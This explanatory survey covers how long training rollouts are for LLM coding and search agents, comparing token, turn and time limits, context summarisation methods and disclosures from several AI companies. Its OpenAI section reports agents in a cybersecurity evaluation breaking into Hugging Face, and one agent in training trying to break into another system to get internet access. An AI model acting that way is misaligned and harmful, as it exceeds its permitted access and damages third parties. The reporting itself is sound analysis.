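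Han and colleagues compared this reward with a plain pass-or-fail reward, starting from the same fine-tuned models. In evaluation, their 30-billion-parameter model averaged 27,600 tokens per issue and scored 63.5% with the new reward, compared with 30,600 tokens and 61.1% with the pass-or-fail reward. A 4-billion-parameter model also used about 10% fewer tokens with the new reward, and its score rose by 2.7 points. The criteria cover more than length, so better guidance about where to look may explain much of the improvement.

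The team had already favoured shorter attempts in fine-tuning. At each step of a demonstration, it generated several possible actions and kept the most useful one, penalising long or redundant actions. Training on these demonstrations reduced the larger model's average attempt from 77 steps to 69 and raised its score from 56.4% to 59.2%. The examples an agent sees before reinforcement learning can therefore affect how long its rollouts are at the start.

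SWE-MILE has no explicit penalty for length. Cui and colleagues give each action a small credit for measurable progress, meaning that the agent has found a relevant file or made a failing test pass. When the task is to fix an issue, the measure of progress is:

progress = 0.05 × (share of relevant files seen) + 0.2 × (test progress)

Test progress is the share of originally failing tests that now pass, minus a deduction if the agent has broken others. An action's direct credit is the change in this measure. Opening one of two relevant files for the first time earns 0.025, but reopening it earns nothing. If the agent breaks a test and then repairs it, the loss and gain cancel. The changes over a rollout add up to the final value minus the initial value, which is at most 0.25 regardless of the number of turns.

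Earlier actions also receive a share of the credit for later progress. The action immediately before a successful edit gets 18% of the edit's credit, and an action ten turns earlier gets about 7%. Unlike Kimi-Researcher's reward, this share depends on the distance to the next piece of progress, not to the end of the rollout. The method still rewards some wasted turns, because an unnecessary command just before a successful edit also gets 18%.

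## Search agents and rollouts longer than the context window

The coding agents in the previous section could take between 40 and 150 turns. Some web search agents can make up to 600 tool calls, and the pages they read would soon fill most context windows. Many of these agents therefore delete or condense their history as they work, so their rollouts can be several times as long as the window.

### Why search takes so many tool calls

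A search agent looks for documents and combines what it finds into an answer. In *Lost in the Maze* (2025), each turn contains one tool call, so the agent's tool budget is also its turn limit. A search often returns only links and short extracts, and the agent needs another call to open each page.

Developers also write questions that no single search can answer. *MiroThinker* (2025), the MiroMind team's report on an open research agent, describes replacing exact details in training questions with vague ones, such as "a European capital" for Paris. The agent has to find possible answers and check them against several clues.

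The number of tool calls that fit in a context window depends heavily on how much text each tool returns. In *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the condensed web pages in rollouts with their full text. A hundred pages came to about 1.5 million tokens, or 15,000 each, so a window of 128,000 tokens would hold only about eight. Their agents, like MiroThinker, use a tool in which a second model first extracts the relevant parts of a page.

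### Reported limits and lengths

MiroThinker 1.0 can make up to 600 tool calls within a 256,000-token context window. Both figures are evaluation settings, and the MiroThinker report gives no equivalent limits for reinforcement learning.

The MiroMind team compared its 30-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on four benchmarks. The trained model made substantially more tool calls, and its accuracy was 8–10 points higher on average. The team attributes the gain to deeper interaction, but training may also have improved the model's choice of searches. Some of the extra calls were redundant, and the reward did not penalize them because it covered only correctness and format.

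Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) gives evaluation limits of 128 tool calls and 128,000 tokens. For reinforcement learning, Alibaba compared context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens. All three models improved, but the 64,000-token model earned the highest reward, and its average response grew steadily longer. The comparison favoured that model because Alibaba had used a model with the same limit to choose questions of moderate difficulty for all three.

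*SearchArt* (2026) lists a context of 128,000 tokens and up to 100 tool-call turns in its training setup, and *ToolAnchor* (2026) also allows 100 turns in reinforcement learning. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that deep-search rollouts often reach as many as 128,000 tokens. That figure describes the actual length of rollouts, but "often" is too vague to give a typical value.

Wang and colleagues tested four trained models with limits of 150 turns and 128,000 tokens. The models averaged between 59 and 72 searches and page visits per BrowseComp question, less than half the turn limit. During training, longer rollouts were more likely to fail, so the successful rollouts were probably shorter than the overall average.

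Some projects that describe their agents as "long-horizon" use much lower limits. *VSearcher* (2026) trains agents that search with text and images, and allows 30,000 tokens and 30 tool calls. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to plan trips using a local database of flights, hotels and other travel information, with a limit of 30,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in testing. The successful demonstrations used for fine-tuning averaged 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens, about a third of the training limit. Another model wrote those demonstrations, so they only suggest how long the agents' own rollouts were.

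| Source | Limits in training | Limits in evaluation | Reported lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiroThinker* | Not disclosed | 256,000 tokens; 600 turns | More tool calls after reinforcement learning |
| *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* | 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens compared | 128,000 tokens; 128 tool calls | Grew during training at the 64,000 limit |
| *REDSearcher* | – | – | Often up to 128,000 tokens in training |
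| *SearchArt* | 128,000 tokens; 100 turns | – | – |
| *ToolAnchor* | 100 turns | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | – | 128,000 tokens; 150 turns | 59–72 searches and visits in evaluation |
| *VSearcher* | 30,000 tokens; 30 tool calls | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues (travel planning) | 30,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 10,300 tokens in demonstrations |

### How an agent learns to summarise its history

Rollouts can continue past the context window if the model summarises its work. Lu, Sun and colleagues introduced SUPO, which trains the model to write these summaries, in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (2025). The team, led from ByteDance Seed, presented the work at ACL as *Beyond the Context Window* (2026). Cursor's coding agent also learns to summarise its own history.

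A SUPO rollout works as follows:

1. The agent starts with the task and uses its tools, and the software adds each action and result to the context.
2. After each turn, the software measures the context. The threshold for a summary is 95% of the working context, the most text the model handles at once in training.
3. When the context reaches the threshold, the software drops the latest action and result, and asks the model for a summary.
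4. The software clears the context except for the original task and the new summary, and the agent continues.
5. The rollout ends when the agent answers, reaches 100 steps, or fills the context again after using all its permitted summaries.

Dropping the latest turn in the third step leaves room for the summary even if the last tool result was very long.

A rollout with two summaries becomes three training sequences. The first contains the task, the early tool use and the first summary. The second starts with the task and the first summary, and ends with the second summary. The third starts with the task and the second summary, and ends with the answer. Ordinary training software can process each sequence as if it were a separate rollout.

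The reward depends only on the final answer. SUPO uses GRPO to compare whole rollouts of the same task and applies this rollout's advantage to everything the model wrote in all three sequences. If the answer is correct, training reinforces the summaries as well as the searches.

Lu and colleagues also tried comparing training sequences instead of whole rollouts. Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds after two summaries, and the three failures have none. Comparing rollouts gives the success an advantage of +1.73. Comparing sequences counts the success three times, once for each of its sequences, which raises the group's average and lowers the advantage to +1.00, so long successful rollouts are reinforced less. In the search experiment below, this version scored 49%, four points lower than standard SUPO.

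### How a 334,000-token rollout fits in a 64,000-token window

The example agent from the first section starts with a 4,000-token prompt. Each turn adds 1,600 tokens, of which the agent writes 400 and its tools return 1,200. Over 200 turns, the full history would grow to 324,000 tokens.

With a working context of 64,000 tokens, the threshold is 60,800. For simplicity, suppose the software requests a summary just before the next turn would cross that threshold, and that each summary is 2,000 tokens long.

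| Part of the rollout | Context at the start | Turns | Context at the end, before any summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 35 | 60,000 |
| Second to fifth | 6,000 each | 34 each | 60,400 each |
| Sixth | 6,000 | 29 | 52,400 |

The 200 turns fit into six parts, with five summaries between them. The summaries add 10,000 tokens, bringing the rollout to 334,000, although the context never holds more than about 62,400 at once. Treating the 64,000-token context limit as the maximum rollout length would underestimate this rollout by a factor of five.

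Summarising also reduces the number of processed tokens, from about 32.7 million to 6.7 million.

To calculate the longest possible rollout, a reader needs the number of summaries allowed as well as the working context. Lu and colleagues define

effective context length = working context × (maximum number of summaries + 1)

This slightly overstates the amount of new text, because every part repeats the task and all but the first repeat a summary.

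*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) allows an even larger gap between window and rollout, giving an agent a window of 32,768 tokens and a total budget ten times that, 327,680. The agent works on parts of the task in separate branches, each with its own context, much like the sub-agents in Moonshot's agent swarm.

### What the SUPO experiments found

Lu and colleagues compared SUPO with plain GRPO on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into long series of function calls, and BrowseComp-Plus, which consists of difficult search questions about a fixed collection of documents.

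| Task | Method | Working context | Maximum summaries | Effective context | Accuracy after training | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | GRPO | 32,000 | 0 | 32,000 | 44.5% | 52.1 |
| CodeGym | SUPO | 4,000 | 7 | 32,000 | 47.7% | 54.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GRPO | 64,000 | 0 | 64,000 | 39.0% | 6.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | SUPO | 64,000 | 2 | 192,000 | 53.0% | 19.2 |

SUPO's 14-point gain in search is much larger than its gain on CodeGym, but in search it could use three times as much text as GRPO, so much of the gain may come from the longer rollouts. CodeGym is a fairer test of summarising because both methods could use the same total amount of text. SUPO's lead there is four of the 128 test problems, which is too small to show that summaries improve accuracy. The result does suggest that an agent can work with a window one-eighth the size without losing much accuracy.

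Nearly all of SUPO's training rollouts on BrowseComp-Plus included at least one summary and so filled about 61,000 tokens. During training, SUPO's agents made up to three times as many tool calls as GRPO's, while GRPO's average number of calls fell. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always lengthen search rollouts, and a tight window may lead the agent to make fewer calls.

Even SUPO's average of 19 calls is well below the 59–72 that Wang and colleagues measured, probably in part because SUPO's agents opened full documents while theirs read condensed pages.

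Lu and colleagues then allowed up to 23 summaries in testing, more than in training, and accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 53% to 60%. With 23 summaries, the effective context is about 1.5 million tokens, eight times as long as in training.

SUPO masks rollouts that run out of steps or summaries before answering. When Lu and colleagues removed the mask, more rollouts finished without a summary, and the success rate among those with summaries fell to zero during training. Penalising rollouts that ran out of steps or summaries probably taught the agent to avoid summarising. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus without the mask was 44%, although they stopped this run after three passes through the data instead of five.

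Other search projects also tend to mask overlong rollouts. VSearcher and the travel-planning study exclude them from the update but keep them in the group statistics. Alibaba excluded some of Tongyi's failed rollouts, including ones that reached the length limit without an answer, because training on all failures could make the model collapse. Wang and colleagues instead gave overlong rollouts a reward of zero.

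### Dropping old results or starting again

MiroThinker shortens its history without summaries, by keeping all its reasoning and tool calls but only the five most recent tool results. Kimi-Researcher's context manager works similarly.

With MiroThinker's method, the example agent's context grows by 400 tokens per turn instead of 1,600. After 600 turns it would contain

4,000 + 600 × 400 + 5 × 1,200 = 250,000 tokens

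This just fits in MiroThinker's window, while the full history would be 964,000 tokens long. In a 64,000-token window, the agent could take 135 turns and produce 220,000 tokens before its own reasoning filled the window and it had to stop. An agent that summarises can continue for longer because it condenses its reasoning too.

Tongyi DeepResearch has a mode that condenses its history at every step. The model's context contains only the question, a report that the model keeps updating, and the latest action and its result, so it stays short however many steps the agent takes. Alibaba included examples of this mode in fine-tuning, all of them within 40,000 tokens.

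An agent can also discard its accumulated context and start again. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes restarting as a way to stay within the context budget and avoid bias from a history that has become unreliable. A restart removes earlier mistakes along with anything useful the agent has found. It also complicates the definition of a rollout, because five attempts of 60,000 tokens each could count as one rollout of 300,000 tokens or as five separate rollouts.

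The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a hybrid method for reinforcement learning that sometimes replaces old tool results with a summary and sometimes discards all or part of the history.

### Rollouts beyond 256,000 tokens

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning greatly increased the number of tool calls their research agents made, and that some rollouts grew beyond 256,000 tokens of context. They say these rollouts are extremely expensive, which slows the testing of new ideas.

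To find which part of training took the most time, the study measured training at context lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, using a model with about 30 billion parameters. At 128,000 tokens, generating rollouts took more than 90% of each training step. Most of that time was spent generating the model's own tokens, because each new token requires reading the cache for the whole context. The time spent on tools grew only in proportion to the rollout's length.

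Tool results made up more than 70% of the tokens, so everything else in a 256,000-token rollout would come to fewer than 77,000 tokens.

Yang and colleagues' method, RC3, splits a long rollout into shorter chunks. At each boundary, it keeps the question, the agent's first plan and its last few turns of reasoning, and deletes all raw tool results. Unlike SUPO, RC3 does not use a summary written by the model. When the agent is used after training, it has its full history.

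The team reports that RC3 nearly matched the performance of training on full 128,000-token sequences and was about twice as fast. This is somewhat surprising, because Moonshot found that models trained under tight token budgets often failed to use larger ones. RC3 may avoid this problem because it shortens the agent's context without requiring the agent to finish sooner.

### Whether summaries lose information that matters

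The main objection to summarising is that the summary may omit a detail that the final reward depends on. The agent cannot predict which facts it will need, and once the software has cleared the context, the only way to recover a lost fact is to find it again.

Lu and colleagues give examples of this failure. One CodeGym task asks the agent to compare students' heights pair by pair and count the pairs that meet a condition. Before training, the agent's summary recorded a count of 28 but not which pairs it had already compared, so it could not continue reliably. After training, the summary gave the count and the next pair to compare. In a search task, the agent found the article containing the answer both before and after training, but only the trained agent's summary kept the authors' names, one of which was the answer.

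These are selected examples, but the success rate among rollouts with summaries also rose during training on both tasks. Better summaries or better searching could explain the increase. SUPO's reward cannot distinguish between them, because a poor summary still receives the full reward if the agent later repeats the search whose results were lost and succeeds.

Results are less consistent for agents that have not learned to manage their history this way. Yang and colleagues tested two methods on 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Keeping only the last five tool results raised MiroThinker's score from 72.0% to 73.5% and lowered a Qwen3 model's from 31.0% to 29.6%, differences of one or two questions. The second method, IterResearch, rebuilds the context around an updated report, like Tongyi's mode. It raised the same Qwen3 model's score to 36.9% but lowered the largest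 Qwen3 model's from 53.4% to 49.0%.

Yang and colleagues argue that dropping old tool results loses little, because the model has already restated the useful parts in its reasoning. This is plausible for questions with one short answer, which make up most of these tests. An agent writing a long report with exact figures and citations may need many more details from its early reading.

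## Time limits and how long a rollout takes

Token and turn counts only roughly indicate how long a rollout takes. An agent whose tools return results in a fraction of a second can finish in minutes, while one that writes the same amount of text but keeps running long tests may need an hour. Slow rollouts can delay the rest of training, and some developers stop a rollout after a fixed time, which also limits the number of turns.

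### How long the 50-turn example would last

The example agent from the first section writes 20,000 tokens and makes 50 tool calls. Its duration is roughly

tokens written / tokens per second + tool calls × seconds per call

At 50 tokens per second, an agent takes 400 seconds to generate 20,000 tokens. If it also makes 50 tool calls that take 10 seconds each, the tools add 500 seconds, so the rollout lasts 15 minutes and the agent spends more than half of that time waiting for tools. This estimate leaves out the time needed to start the sandbox, read the tool results and score the attempt.

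| Writing speed | 1 second per tool call | 10 seconds per tool call | 60 seconds per tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens per second | 14 minutes | 22 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 50 tokens per second | 8 minutes | 15 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 200 tokens per second | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 52 minutes |

With one-second calls, the model's speed determines most of the duration. With one-minute calls, it hardly matters.

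A few slow calls can have this effect. Suppose 45 of the 50 calls take one second each, and the other five run a test suite that takes four minutes. At 50 tokens per second, the rollout lasts about 27 minutes, 20 of them spent on tests. Doubling the speed of the test suite would save ten minutes, twice as much as generating tokens four times as fast.

Simple tool calls can be much faster than 10 seconds. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft mathematics model that runs Python code while it reasons. A call took 0.3 seconds on average, even when a training step made 45,000 calls. Each step had 16,384 rollouts, so a rollout averaged fewer than three calls and less than a second of total waiting. The rollouts were also short, with a limit of 8,000 tokens in the first stage of training and 12,000 in the next two. During the first stage, the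 average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 4,000.

*Orchard* (2026) reports a similar delay of 0.28 seconds per command for the agent-training framework of the same name. Over fifty commands, the delay would total 14 seconds.

### Published times

Developers rarely publish times for their training rollouts. None of the Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek model reports described earlier gives a time limit in minutes. Limits on tokens and turns are more common. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), for example, gives limits of 65,536 tokens and 60 turns for training a coding agent. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists the events that end a rollout, including a final answer, a used-up tool budget and a full context, but not a time limit.

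Most of the available figures come from the appendices of open projects and from papers about training systems, which measure time because their goal is to reduce it. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which describes a lightweight sandbox for coding agents, limits the agent's interaction to 300 seconds. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a report on command-line agents, allows 1,800 seconds for the agent and 120 seconds for the final tests.

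RollArt, a training system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, provides the most detailed measurements. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RollArt*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on software issues, which typically take 30 to 50 turns in their setup. A successful training iteration, with a batch size of 128, took 366 seconds on average:

| Part of the iteration | Share of time |
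|---|---|
| Generating text | 54% |
| Updating the model | 23% |
| Starting the environments | 15% |
| Everything else, including running commands | 8% |

The agents spent more time waiting for their environments to start than for commands to run. Because the update took almost a quarter of the iteration, even the slowest rollout probably lasted less than five minutes. When some environments failed to start properly, the average iteration took 513 seconds, and starting environments accounted for 78% of the rollout time.

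Gao and colleagues also describe a week-long run in which Alibaba used more than 3,000 processors to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product Qoder. Responses reached 46,000 tokens, and the average number of turns ranged from 1 to 48 depending on the task. The longest iteration lasted an hour and a half.

*ROME*, another Alibaba agent, works on software and command-line tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on ROME, estimates that the rollout stage can last hundreds of seconds and that environments can take more than 15% of training time. Both figures come from earlier papers and do not describe ROME's own training.

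*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) reports experiments that the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis ran with open models. One coding rollout took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours. In that experiment, 3–8% of rollouts reached the context limit of 128,000 tokens.

| Source | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Orchard* | One command | 0.28 seconds |
| Shang and colleagues | One tool call, on average | 0.3 seconds |
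| *SWE-MiniSandbox* | Limit on the agent's interaction | 5 minutes |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Limit on the agent, excluding final tests | 30 minutes |
| SWE-Master | Limit on one rollout | 90 minutes |
| Gao and colleagues | One training iteration, on average | 6 minutes |
| Gao and colleagues | Longest iteration in the Qoder run | 1.5 hours |
| Chen and colleagues | One unusually slow rollout | 2 hours 5 minutes |

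The table has no average duration for a single rollout. The nearest figure from a large developer is DeepSeek's median sandbox lifetime of 15 to 17 minutes.

### Why one slow rollout holds up the rest

In synchronous training, the system updates the model only after a whole batch has finished, so each batch takes as long as its slowest rollout, or straggler.

Large batches almost always contain a rollout that takes much longer than the rest. Suppose 99% of rollouts take 15 minutes and 1% take an hour. A batch of 512 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one hour-long rollout, so nearly every batch takes an hour. If all 512 run at once, the average rollout is active for only about a quarter of that time.

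The Qoder run had a similar spread. In every training step, the longest response was more than five times the average, and at one point it was nine times the average. The number of turns varied even more, with a maximum over 40 times the average.

Some systems also make agents wait for each other at every turn. They collect the tool calls from all rollouts, run them together, and start the next turn only when the last result arrives. Gao and colleagues tested this with artificial delays averaging 10 seconds per turn. Letting each rollout continue at its own pace made training steps 1.23 times as fast when the delays varied little and 2.27 times as fast when they varied widely. The average delay was the same in both cases, so average tool time alone is not enough to predict how long training will take.

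Running out of memory can cause further delays. Shang and colleagues at first gave every processor the same number of rollouts. When the rollouts on one processor outgrew its memory, the software dropped half of them and later repeated the lost work. The team then assigned new rollouts according to how much free memory each processor had.

### Asynchronous training and stale rollouts

Asynchronous training, which Z.ai and DeepSeek also use, updates the model while some rollouts are still running. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes this approach for Prime Intellect's 106-billion-parameter model. Whenever a group of rollouts finishes, new ones take its place. When an updated model is ready, the system briefly pauses generation, loads the new weights and continues the unfinished rollouts. Moonshot's partial rollouts also carry unfinished attempts across updates.

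Senghaas and colleagues found these methods critical for training on long contexts. They could initially train on sequences of up to 48,000 tokens, but some harder environments needed at least 64,000. Moving intermediate data out of the processors' memory raised the maximum to 72,000.

The drawback is staleness, the gap between the version of the model that generated a rollout and the version being trained on it. A stale rollout's successes and failures partly reflect behavior that training may have since changed, and too much staleness can make training unstable.

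With agents, the environment can be out of date too. Chen and colleagues point out that a newer model may have to continue in a sandbox that contains an older model's half-finished edits. The reward then depends partly on work the newer model would not have done. They suspect this contributed to a low success rate in one of their experiments, but they did not test it separately.

Developers therefore limit staleness, though their limits differ widely. By default, RollArt uses only rollouts started by the current version of the model or the one before it, whereas two of the SemiAnalysis experiments allowed a gap of 16 steps. Such a limit also restricts how long a rollout can take, as in GLM-5's training. If RollArt updated the model every six minutes, the 15-minute rollout in the example would become too old before it finished.

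Gao and colleagues measured the benefit of asynchronous training on a 32-billion-parameter model. Their baseline updated the model synchronously but already let each rollout use its tools independently. Generating the next batch during the update made training 1.52 times as fast. The complete RollArt system was 2.05 times as fast as the baseline, but much of the extra gain probably came from matching tasks to suitable processors. Letting rollouts use older versions of the model shortened training steps by a factor of at most 1.22, and even a limit of two versions slightly delayed the model's later progress.

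Even in asynchronous training, the training processors sit idle if the system generates rollouts too slowly. In the Qoder run, five processors generated rollouts for every one that trained the model, yet the training processors were still idle for up to 62% of an iteration. In the SemiAnalysis experiments, the training processors were idle for 30–74% of the time. Idle time was highest when training a GLM-5 agent whose average number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51 during the run, which made each rollout slower to generate.

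Slow sandboxes can also limit the supply of rollouts. *Sandman* (2026), based on 122 production training runs, explains that a rollout waiting for a sandbox still occupies one of a limited number of slots. In a SemiAnalysis experiment with 960 simultaneous rollouts, some sandboxes took an hour to start. The team later traced the delay to a limit on its account.

Another remedy is to start more rollouts than training needs and discard the rest once enough have finished. In RollArt, this made the rollout stage up to 1.62 times as fast on mathematics tasks. Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the rollouts in one experiment, mainly because response lengths varied so much. Like Z.ai's rules for discarding rollouts, this method probably lowers the average length of the rollouts used for training.

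### How a time limit restricts length

A time limit restricts the number of turns even when the developer sets no turn limit. *OpenThoughts-Agent* has no maximum number of turns, and its appendix notes that the timeout effectively sets one. The approximate maximum is

time limit / (writing time per turn + tool time per turn)

The example agent takes 18 seconds per turn, 8 to write 400 tokens and 10 for its tool call, so it could complete 100 turns in 30 minutes. If each tool call took one minute, it could complete only 26. Under the five-minute limit in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, it could complete 16 turns with 10-second calls, about a third of its task.

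The limit that a rollout reaches first can also vary by task. SWE-Master allowed 150 turns and 90 minutes, an average of 36 seconds per turn. An agent that averaged 18 seconds per turn would reach the turn limit after 45 minutes, but one that averaged 68 seconds would run out of time after 79 turns.

Unlike a token limit, a time limit allows more or less work depending on the hardware. Running more rollouts on the same processors can slow each one down, so an agent that finishes a task on a lightly loaded system might run out of time on a busy one.

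### Scoring a rollout that runs out of time

The effect of a timeout on learning depends on whether it stops a single tool call or the whole rollout. In rStar2-Agent, code that runs too long produces a timeout message, and the model can try something else. The failed call takes time but does not determine the reward.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* gives a rollout a reward of zero when the whole rollout runs out of time, but masks temporary failures of the sandbox or network so that the model is not penalised for them. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) instead masks every rollout in which the agent's code exceeds the time limit.

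Giving timed-out rollouts zero reward encourages the agent to finish sooner, but it also penalises the agent for delays caused by a slow server. Masking those rollouts avoids that problem but gives the agent less reason to write efficient code. SWE-Master's half reward for unsubmitted solutions is a compromise between the two.

Giving timed-out rollouts a reward of zero did not reliably prevent timeouts in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. In one training run, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.51 and then fell to 0.14, by which time about 80% of rollouts were timing out. *OpenThoughts-Agent* attributes the collapse to the same pressure to explore that had earlier improved the agent. In a second run, which used the same method with different tasks, the timeout rate stayed between 18% and 36% and the average reward rose from 0.54 to 0.73. The first run may have failed to recover because the model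 learns nothing about finishing sooner from a task on which all eight attempts time out.

Timeouts can also make an improvement look like a decline. Before the collapse, the first run's agent raised its average score on a set of software issues from 0.19 to 0.33, counting unfinished attempts as zero. Among finished attempts, the average fell from 0.65 to 0.54. These figures imply that the share of attempts that finished rose from about 29% to 61%. The agent was completing harder tasks that had previously timed out, which lowered the average among finished attempts.

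## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cursor disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' weights private and publish little about how they train them, so most of the evidence about the length of their training rollouts is indirect. OpenAI has written about training a model for long-running work, and a Google DeepMind researcher has speculated about the longest rollouts a laboratory might use, but neither gave a limit or an average. For Anthropic, the best evidence is a press report about its spending on training tasks. The companies may have published figures elsewhere, such as in their system cards, which mainly report safety tests of new models.

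Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own models for it, has disclosed much more.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model "trained for long-running tasks" but does not give the length of its training rollouts. The post does mention actions that unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", but in a passage about monitoring models in use.

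The post's best evidence about training is that OpenAI found its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts and trained the new model to do this better. That training may have used long rollouts, or shorter ones that tested whether the model still followed an early instruction. The original problem also suggests that people were using the earlier models for longer than their training had prepared them for.

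OpenAI's accounts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, give some durations, but for evaluation rather than training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to their tasks. Many kept working days after finding the correct answer, so some attempts probably lasted days. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the restart of cybersecurity evaluations to July 7, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19. An attempt that began after the restart could have lasted up to about 12 days by then. Some of that time may have been idle, because agents sometimes waited for each other's permission to act.

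The same technical report describes earlier events that did happen in training. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It reasoned "over an extended period" and tried to break into another system to get internet access. The report does not give the length of that period, but the episode shows how an impossible task can produce a long rollout, since the agent cannot finish it successfully.

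Agents also left messages on an improvised message board that existed for weeks. The board's lifetime doesn't show how long a rollout lasted, because many separate agents wrote on it. For example, the agent that asked for a missing file on May 12 was not the one that searched for it the next day.

### Google DeepMind

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers would not train models on year-long attempts, but perhaps "over a week or a month at most". He argued that a model trained to deceive would most likely learn to seek reward within the length of its training tasks, rather than pursue the much longer-term goals that would motivate a takeover.

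Wiblin's summary of the episode presents this as current practice ("for now, we're running it over a week at most"). The transcript does not support that wording, because Shah began with "maybe" and was talking about what developers were going to do. He also said his opinions were his own, not Google's. The interview appeared in June 2026, but he recorded it before Anthropic released the third version of its safety policy in February.

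Shah's remark is therefore an informed guess about an upper bound in training, while OpenAI's "weeks" describes models in use. We can't conclude from the two that OpenAI trains on longer rollouts than Google.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is the most detailed account of rollouts from a company selling a closed model. Cursor started from the open weights of Kimi K2.5 and trained the model further, first on code and then with reinforcement learning in a copy of the software its customers use. The reward depends on the state of the code when the agent finishes.

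The report gives no limit on tokens, turns or time. Federico Cassano, who led the research at Cursor, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the model during training, gave rough figures in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, adds details about how the agent summarises its work.

| Figure | What it describes | Stage |
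|---|---|---|
| About 50 turns | Dzhulgakov's example of a rollout | Reinforcement learning |
| 5–10 minutes, or longer | Dzhulgakov's estimate of a rollout's duration | Reinforcement learning |
| "Millions of tokens" | How far Cursor extends rollouts, according to Cassano | Reinforcement learning |
| Hundreds of tool calls | What an agent might need on a long task | Explanation of the length penalty |
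| 200,000 tokens | Composer 2's context window | Finished model |
| 32,000, then 256,000 tokens | Length of training sequences | Continued pretraining |
| 40,000 and 80,000 tokens | Context lengths that trigger a summary | Evaluation |
| 170 turns | One attempt at a hard benchmark problem | Evaluation |

Dzhulgakov's figures imply 6 to 12 seconds per turn. He was explaining to a general audience what a rollout is, so his figure of 50 turns is better read as a typical order of magnitude than as a measured average.

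Cassano's "millions of tokens" is harder to interpret. If he meant the total text in a rollout, two million tokens would take 1,250 turns at 1,600 tokens per turn, as in the first section's example. At Dzhulgakov's pace, those turns would take two to four hours, and an agent with a 200,000-token window would need at least nine summaries. If he meant processed tokens, the 50-turn example already reaches 2.2 million. He was explaining how summaries let an agent continue beyond its window, which suggests he meant total text. Such rollouts would last much longer than the usual five to ten minutes and would probably be uncommon.

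Composer 2 learns to summarise its history much as SUPO's search agents do. Cassano and Rush report that its summaries average about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for a system that relied on detailed instructions. In evaluation, the trained summaries halved the errors caused by condensing the history.

Unlike SUPO, Cursor does not mask rollouts that exceed the maximum length. Small-scale tests showed no benefit from masking, and the summaries keep all but a few rollouts within the limit.

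Cursor also penalises length:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and k and q control the shape of the curve. The penalty rises more slowly as a rollout gets longer. For example, if x counted only tool calls, with k = 1 and q = 0.5, going from 3 calls to 8 would add 2 to the penalty, and so would going from 99 to 120. Nebius's penalty instead rises by the same amount for every turn after the tenth.

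Cursor includes the text that tools return in its penalty, so an agent loses some reward when it opens large files unnecessarily. DeepSeek leaves this text out of its penalty for V4.1-Flash. Cursor's penalty also taught Composer 2 to make several tool calls at once, so a rollout of 50 turns could contain well over 50 calls.

Average rollout length probably rose during training, because Cursor sampled harder tasks more often in the later stages and judged difficulty partly by how many turns and reasoning tokens the model used. The report still leaves tasks that would take a person hours largely to future versions, which will need better ways to learn from long attempts. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 followed the same training recipe.

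Cursor also trains on real customer sessions and releases an updated model every few hours. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor is trying to shorten this interval but will have to lengthen it again as the model works on longer tasks. This suggests that the sessions it trains on mostly finish within a few hours.

### Anthropic and the market for training tasks

AI companies also buy tasks from outside suppliers, and their requests give some indication of what they train on. For the research organisation Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at task suppliers, newer AI developers and leading laboratories. They cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. We can't infer task length from that budget, because it could buy many short tasks or fewer long ones.

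The interviewees described growing interest in longer tasks, but the article gives no typical length in hours, turns or tokens. A founder of one supplier called long tasks the future direction and gave the example of an agent that works through several browser tabs and then submits a result. Such a task might take minutes, so "long-horizon" in this market does not necessarily mean the days or weeks that OpenAI describes.

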